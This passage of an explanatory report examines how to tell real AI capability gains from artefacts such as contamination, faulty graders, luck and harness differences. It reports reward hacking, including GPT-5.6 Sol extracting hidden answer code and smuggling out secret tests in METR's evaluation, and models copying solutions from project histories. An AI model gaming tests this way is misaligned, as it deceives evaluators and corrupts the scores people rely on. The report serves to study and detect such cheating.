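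Scoring each difficulty level separately also helps. An average score that stays flat may combine easy problems the model has mastered with hard ones it never solves. In that case, adding problems of intermediate difficulty might restart progress.

The simplest remedy for groups in which every attempt fails is to make more attempts, but this soon takes a lot of computation. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, it needs about 693. Sun and colleagues also tried saving up to three recent successes per problem and adding them to later groups. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to settle at a high score. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

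Partial credit is more efficient when failures are near misses. Mehta and colleagues examined a coding model's failed attempts at DeepSWE, a benchmark of requests for new software features, and found that the median failure passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In their training, a program that met 3 of 12 requirements earned a reward of 0.25. But partial credit can encourage a model to gain points by breaking something elsewhere, so they gave zero reward to any program that broke a previously working feature.

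Easier tasks help only if they teach something the hard task needs. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the hard task, HAS. The model mastered HAS after training on REGEX, which also involves finding patterns in the tape, but its score stayed low after COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers. Where worked solutions exist, supervised fine-tuning can replace the missing signal because it gives feedback on every step. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyse, supervised fine-tuning succeeds on problems too long for reinforcement learning alone.

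While the score is still near zero, a fitted ceiling does not show whether training has hit a temporary plateau or a true limit, and even partial credit can mislead. On both HAS and PREPEND, the partial-credit score rose and then levelled off while almost no programs were fully correct. The share of fully correct programs later jumped to nearly 100% on HAS but stayed at zero on PREPEND.

To test whether a run has stalled for lack of signal or reached a ceiling, a developer can start several short runs from the same saved version of the model, one with larger groups, one with partial credit and one with intermediate problems. If the model begins to solve the hard problems occasionally in any of them, the original run lacked signal. If the groups contain plenty of successes and failures but the score stays at the same level in every run, a ceiling is the better explanation, at least for that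 model and that family of methods. If every run stays at zero, the developer cannot tell which explanation is right, so they should decide before starting how much compute to spend before giving up.

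## Checking that a higher score is a real gain

A model's score can rise smoothly, or jump from zero to nearly 100%, without the model getting better at the task people care about. This can happen for several reasons, and each needs its own check. The model may have seen the answers during training or found a way to earn points without doing the task. The grading program may be faulty, or the developers may have published the luckiest of many results.

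### Test problems in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, is hard to avoid when a test uses public material. Each problem in SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, comes from an issue that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check that the issue is fixed and that everything else still works. The human fix is on the internet, where an AI developer may collect it as training data.

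In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that experts had reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it that February. One sign of trouble was that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the problem statement did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that the project might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

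To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 was given the human fix and had 15 turns to get details from the other model. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer itself. All three models reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini reproduced such material when given only a problem's identification code.

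This is strong evidence that the models had already seen some of the problems, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that can solve 75% of the problems unaided would score 81% if it had also memorized the fixes to 120 of the 500, assuming those were of average difficulty. Either contamination or real progress could therefore explain a gain of that size.

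A model may still benefit from having seen a fix even if it can't recite it. A better check is to write new problems of the same kind and difficulty after the model's training data was collected, then compare its scores on the old and new problems. OpenAI also recommends that benchmark creators protect their tests with passwords, and that developers filter out any file containing a canary string, a unique marker placed in test material so that it can be found and removed. These steps don't address training on similar but different questions, which is legitimate but can still make comparisons unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues handled that problem by giving every model the same task training before comparing them.

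### Faulty graders

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of its hidden tests reject correct work. The company audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
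|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the code that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the problem statement leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case of the first kind, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem statement, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the record. The audit could also have missed many tests with the opposite fault, accepting wrong answers, because that fault mostly affects problems that models pass, and the audit largely left those out.

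OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of Verified, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

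In the second audit, the engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. But both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the other 445. Including some unflagged tasks would also have shown how readily the reviewers found fault with any task.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which suggests that the 30% of tasks claimed to be broken are not all impossible. Even on the agents' lower count, about 170 tasks had a main fault other than lenient tests. That leaves 561 tasks, or 76.7%, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of the 170. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers, so broken tasks can inflate a score as well as lower it.

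OpenAI did both audits itself, and because it sells models that compete on these tests, it has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But it also published examples from Verified that anyone can check, admitted that its own models were contaminated, and contradicted its own earlier advice. Epoch AI provides some outside support by labeling that benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

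Expert review is not enough on its own. Three experts examined every candidate problem before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, but faulty problems still got through. An evaluator can also run the tests on several correct solutions by different programmers and on solutions with deliberate mistakes. After that, someone should read a random sample of the passes and failures.

### Training too hard on an imperfect reward

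A grader's faults matter more when a model trains on its scores, because training makes any behaviour that earns reward more common, whether or not it helps with the task. Reward hacking means raising the score without accomplishing the intended task.

The best-known measurements come from tasks such as summarising, where no program can check an answer. Developers instead train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this goes on too long. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small reward model's score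 kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the true score followed

**R(d) = d(α − β log d)**

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α reflects how much the training helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. When d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, the true score is back where it started.

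Suppose that a company trains a model to write summaries, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and that the measured gain happens to equal d:

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 8.0 | −0.32 |

In the last row, the measured score is at its highest, but the summaries are worse than they were before training. Someone who saw only the middle column would report steady improvement.

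Some kinds of random error in the reward model would not cause this fall. If true scores were normally distributed and the measured score added independent, normally distributed noise, picking answers with high measured scores would still improve the true score, but by less than the measured score suggested. The fall must therefore have another cause. Random errors might occasionally be so large that the highest measured scores are mostly due to error. The reward model might also have a systematic fault, such as overrating confident wording, which the language model can exploit more and more.

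The decline was fairly predictable. Gao and colleagues also studied a simpler method, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The formula they chose for this method using results up to n = 1,000 also held for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not raise the peak.

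These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. They derived a best achievable gain that grows roughly in proportion to

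**√min(log M, K)**

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more true improvement without more data, and data helps slowly. In their experiments M grew 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The formula fitted Aouad and colleagues' results very well, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the experiments support slow growth more strongly than the exact law. They also used a large reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written instead of training a new one.

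To catch over-optimisation, a developer can have people, or a better grader, periodically score a sample of the model's answers, and keep those scores out of training. If the scores fall while the training reward rises, the developer should go back to the version that scored highest. The same check works for rewards based on software tests, although Gao's formula may not describe those rewards.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

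A model can also exploit a flaw while taking the test. The news site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Cheating had a much larger effect on a result that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, a quantity introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

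**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. It is also an average over very different tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

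METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions.

METR's standard rule is to mark such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). For the same model behaviour, leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

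For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks, succeeds without cheating in five, cheats in four and fails in one. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 90% if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule, its horizon is around 12 hours. Under the other two, the 50% point lies among longer tasks, and METR has few of those. Its current set, introduced in January, has 228 tasks, and only 31 take people 8 hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

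METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, which rules out the two larger figures. Dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure has a wide interval and depends on METR having recognised the cheating. It may also understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it fairly. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would help show whether it could.

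METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Anyone who reports a score should say how many attempts involved cheating and give the result under each rule for scoring those attempts. If the result hardly changes between rules, it matters little which one is right. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, and several people review the ones it flags.

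Time horizons are uncertain even without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The times humans take on the tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single estimate.

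Equal proportional gains in time horizon may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The problem persists with newer models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

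### Luck and the best of many runs

Even with a sound test and a model that doesn't cheat, a score depends partly on luck, and the best of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 3 points above the true level on average. With a hundred versions, it will be about 5 points above.

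If the versions differ in true ability, part of the winner's lead is real. When true ability and luck both follow normal distributions, the real share is the variance of true ability divided by the total variance. If the standard deviation is 1 point for true ability and 2 points for luck, that share is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The best of ten versions would then lead the average by about 3.4 points, of which about 0.7 would be real.

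METR ran into this problem when it tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The models had to speed up a training program that people had already heavily optimised. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%.

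The remedy is to choose the best version on one set of problems and report its score on another. METR similarly selects and adjusts harnesses on a small development set before running the main test. A developer who reports a best score should also report how many versions were compared and their average score.

Small tests leave even more room for luck. Suppose a model solves 1 of 20 tasks before training and 5 of the same 20 afterwards, a fivefold increase from 5% to 25%. The evidence of improvement is strongest if the model still solves the task it solved before and has gained four others. If training had made no difference, each of those four changes would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance that all four would be gains is 1/2^4, or about 6%, and the chance that all four would go in the same direction, up or down, is 12.5%.

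If the model instead lost the task it could solve before and gained five others, the evidence is weaker, because at least five of six changes would go in the same direction about 22% of the time by luck alone. The size of the improvement is also very uncertain, since 5 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 49%.

Picking the best of several comparisons makes it more likely that a higher score is due to chance. If a developer runs ten comparisons with no real improvement, and four tasks change result in each, there is a 48% chance that at least one comparison will show four gains and no losses.

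The same percentages on 200 tasks would be convincing. Going from 10 solved to 50 means the model solved at least 40 new tasks. Even if it failed all 10 it had solved before and solved 50 new ones, luck would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a million times. This assumes that the tasks are independent, which 200 slight variations on one puzzle would not be. Repeating the original 20 tasks many times would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it would still show only how the model does on those 20.

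## What benchmark histories show

Confirming a single gain in all these ways does not show whether gains come steadily, so forecasters look at a benchmark's history, the record of the best score at each date. The history shows whether the best score rose, how fast, and whether extending the earlier scores would have come close to predicting the later ones.

A benchmark's history is much weaker evidence about the effect of training on the task, because successive record holders also differ in size, data and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and prompts during a test). Developers also seldom disclose whether they trained for the benchmark, and on GSM8K the gap between newer and older models disappeared when both received the same task training.

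A record is also the best of many scores, so luck inflates it more as the number of models grows. Partly for this reason, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid records in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The growing number of models probably explains little of the recent progress, though. The research group Epoch AI was tracking 143 models when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and now tracks 242, according to its profile of that model, *GPT-5 Pro*. If all of them were equally good and their scores followed a normal distribution, the extra 99 would raise the expected record by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

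A single odd result can make a benchmark history misleading. One version of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The next best model built on the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that isolated spikes can come from leaked answers or overfitting to the benchmark.

### Percentage points and log-odds

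Scores crowd together near 0 and 100%, so equal gains in percentage points can represent very different amounts of progress. One remedy is to convert a score p into log-odds:

**ln(p / (1 − p))**

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of failures, adds 0.75. Going from 5% to 10% also adds 0.75.

Two recent histories look very different on either scale. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the model works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Its best score was 3.0% in May 2025, 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.0% for the model of that name, in the company's own table of results. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems. Its best score was about 5% in July 2025, 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September.

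| Test and period | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, May 2025 to February 2026 | 9.1 | 0.58 |
| ARC-AGI-2, February to July 2026 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, July to September 2026 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to May 2026 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, May to September 2026 | 12.4 | 0.95 |

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 had to slow in percentage points, because only 15.4 points remained after February, less than two months of progress at the earlier pace. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the slowdown of about 70% on that scale is more informative. The test itself could still have caused that slowdown. If 4% of the tasks were impossible, no score could exceed 96%, and log-odds would flatten too. That seems less likely, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two people without special training.

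With so few dates, the averages also leave out many changes in pace. GPT-5 Pro scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2025. If the best systems of the time scored about the same, log-odds rose by about 0.4 a month before October and 0.8 a month from October to February. On that assumption, progress was slow, then fast, then slow again after February. Which results count as records is also partly a matter of choice. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in April but ranked it second, so the top score on that list was already higher.

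### How changes to a test alter its history

FrontierMath's apparent acceleration depends heavily on a change to its problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. This left 43, of which 41 are private and normally count towards the score. The 48% score is from the original set, and the 97.6% score is from the corrected one.

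GPT-5.4 Pro has a score on both. It solved 38% of the original private problems, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports, and Doroshenko lists it at 58.5% on the corrected set. That is a gain of 20 points for the same model. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the original problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and has 19.5% on the corrected ones in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which collects Epoch AI's results. Adding the corrected-set scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a fairer history:

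| Model | Released | Corrected Tier 4 set | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 19.5% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 58.5% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The score rose by 7.8 percentage points a month between October and March and by 6.5 between March and September, so progress in percentage points did not accelerate. In log-odds, the monthly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.56, a much smaller increase than the one from 0.29 to 0.95 in the mixed series. Part of the rise to 0.56 depends on a single problem. If Astra had solved 39 of the 41 problems instead of 40, the second figure would have been 0.44.

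The corrected set is already of little use for measuring the record, because LLM Reference lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in late September, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. LLM Reference also lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon at 78.0%, so the record does little to predict how well a particular new model will do.

The original series also changed over time. From November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because they increasingly ran out, but it reran only a selection of recent, strong models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In January it found faults affecting two problems and adjusted several scores. It had also tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems, against about 9 for the previous record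 holder, Gemini 3 Pro.

A lead of six problems is substantial, but smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each, but only four of those problems were solved in both runs.

High scores could also come from training on the test problems, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. These results give no sign that access helped, though the difference is not statistically significant.

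Faulty problems can also make a benchmark appear to have a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models of GPT-5's time would together solve less than 70% of the benchmark, even with unlimited repeated attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the original private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of FrontierMath, and 82% on the corrected version. Faulty problems therefore probably accounted for some of the apparent ceiling. The estimate also applied only to the models of that time, not to their successors.

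### ARC-AGI-3 on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a model must explore, work out the goal and reach it. The ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026. The best score in the launch paper, as revised in April, was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

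Whether progress accelerated in this history depends on the scale used. The pace more than tripled in percentage points, from about 7 a month to about 24, but hardly changed in log-odds, from about 1.1 a month to 1.0. Three scores are too few to establish a steady trend. The log-odds are also only a rough guide here, because the test also rewards players for using few actions, so a score of 30% is not simply a 30% chance of winning.

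On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differ in how the model keeps track of a long game. On the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that it can keep working from them.

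| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra with the adapter scored 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the full test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

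Going from 62.7% to 99.9% is a gain of 6.4 in log-odds, more than all the progress on the standard harness since March (5.8). But the 6.4 depends on very small differences near 100%. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the gap between them is 3.7.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses greatly overstates the improvement between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the gain on the same harness was 55 points rather than 92.

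ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness is better for tracking progress over time because it gives every company's model the same interface. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's features, but it is of little use for measuring progress until earlier models have comparable scores. Some of those models might also have done much better with their reasoning preserved.

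With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It describes an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. Progress on a single game can therefore be abrupt.

### Why combined measures look smoother

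Combined measures smooth out jumps, as averages over many skills do. A gain of 40 points on one of 20 tests raises the average by 2 points. Random errors in the individual scores also partly cancel.

Replacing saturated tests has a separate effect. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and assumes that

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)**

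where p is the model's score and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose that α is 0.2 for two tests, with difficulties of 140 and 160:

| Model's ability | Easier test | Harder test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% |

The easier test gains 38 points in the first step and 2 in the last, while the harder one gains 10 in the first and 38 in the last. Their average rises by 24, 24 and 20 points, which looks much steadier than either test alone. The index estimates C directly, so it can keep rising after a test saturates, as long as the best models still score differently on harder tests.

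The smooth index is not enough to forecast performance on a particular task. In the example, a forecaster who correctly predicted that ability would rise from 150 to 160 would also need to know the new test's difficulty to predict that the score would rise from 12% to 50%. The size of an index point also depends on the formula, so equal increases in the index may not mean equal increases in usefulness.

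Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis starts from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that do not use this kind of reasoning. The exact date of the change is hard to establish because individual scores are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which is about four months of progress at the later rate.

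The record may now be rising even faster. Epoch AI lists a best score of 173, up from 151 for GPT-5 Pro, the leader when it came out in October 2025. At 14 points a year, that 22-point rise would take about 19 months, until May 2027. If the new record holder came out in 2026, it was at least four months ahead of that pace. One exceptional model could cause such a lead, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change in the rate.

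METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also combines results from many tasks. Its growth rate depends strongly on which models go into the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
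| From 2023 on | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| From 2024 on | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, all three fits would give roughly the same doubling time. The shorter times for later periods suggest that growth sped up, but the last fit covers the shortest period, so it is the most sensitive to a few recent models. METR changed its method that March and lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, which would tend to lengthen the shortest doubling time. A forecaster could describe any of these fits as steady exponential growth and still be wrong by a factor of almost five after a year. Forecasters should therefore give the starting date of their fit and explain why they chose it.

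### The best score for a given amount of compute

Benchmark records can rise because developers train with more compute or because they use the same compute better. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new evaluations of language models. For each model, they estimated the compute used to pretrain its base model. They then estimated the score a strong developer could expect with that much compute after the later stages of training.

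They define this attainable score as the 98th percentile of scores among models with the same compute, which is less sensitive than the maximum to lucky or contaminated models. They fitted it with the same kind of logistic curve that forecasters use, but predicted scores from the logarithm of pretraining compute instead of the loss. To test whether the curve changes over time, they divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. If the curve had not changed, about 98% of the newer models would score below the old one.

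The scores in the table are the estimates for 10^24 FLOPs. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens takes roughly this much compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Did the curve hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
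| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Less well at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it moved up |

"Yes" means that between 96% and 100% of newer models fell below the curve, against a target of 98%. This standard is lenient, because the test fails only if more than 4% of newer models beat the curve, twice the intended share. A flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well, with an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

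Zhang and colleagues ran a longer and more persuasive test. They evaluated about 2,400 further models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and compared them with curves fitted to the earlier data. On most tasks, even the best new models stayed below the old curve. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the improvement came mostly from models with a lot of pretraining compute.

The change in mathematics is especially large at a fixed model size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. The MMLU-Pro rise is compatible with a stable relationship between compute and score, because training a model of the same size on more text uses more compute.

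Later stages of training also make a large difference in mathematics. Base models score close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. This fits the idea that explicit training produces gains that pretraining alone would not. But Zhang and colleagues compared models that other people had built, so they could not isolate the effect of training on mathematics. Newer pretraining data might also contain more worked solutions. Compute is a fairly stable guide to the attainable score on the other tasks, but in mathematics a forecaster also has to predict how much training methods will improve.

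Contamination could have produced some of the gains in mathematics too. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in leading models by comparing their log-odds on AIME 2025, a competition held that February, with their log-odds on an older test, MATH-500. If models released after the competition had seen its answers, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The comparison could have missed a modest effect, and it would not detect contamination that raised scores on both tests.

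## Testing new versions of the trained task

A model can do well on held-out problems because it has learned the task, or because it has learned conventions that those problems share with the training set, such as the names of the allowed actions or the format of the answer. To find out which, researchers test the model on new versions of the task. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from most to least similar to the training problems. The examples are for a model trained to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a box.

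| Kind of test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | Other boxes and speeds from the same ranges | The model learned more than the training examples themselves |
| Harder instances | Faster balls, boxes with more sides | The skill extends to the difficulty tested, but not necessarily further |
| Changed rules or interface | A different answer format or harness | The model follows the instructions it gets, at least for this kind of change |
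| Recombined skills | A box that both rotates and moves | The model can use skills together that it practised separately |
| A different method | A problem that the trained approach cannot solve | The model can find an approach that training did not reward |

To pass, a model has to score higher on the changed version of the task than it did before training. The base model may already do well on that version, so a high score alone doesn't measure what training added.

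### Harder, recombined and unfamiliar problems

Sun and colleagues used bouncing balls for this purpose in DELTA, their collection of programming problems. The model had to write a function that takes a time and returns each ball's position. The problems came in six families: a rotating ball, a rotating box, a moving box, gravity, several boxes and several balls. (The "balls" are polygons, so their rotation matters.) The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems from each family, all at the lowest difficulty, Basic. After the jump near step 200, they tested it on three kinds of new problem.

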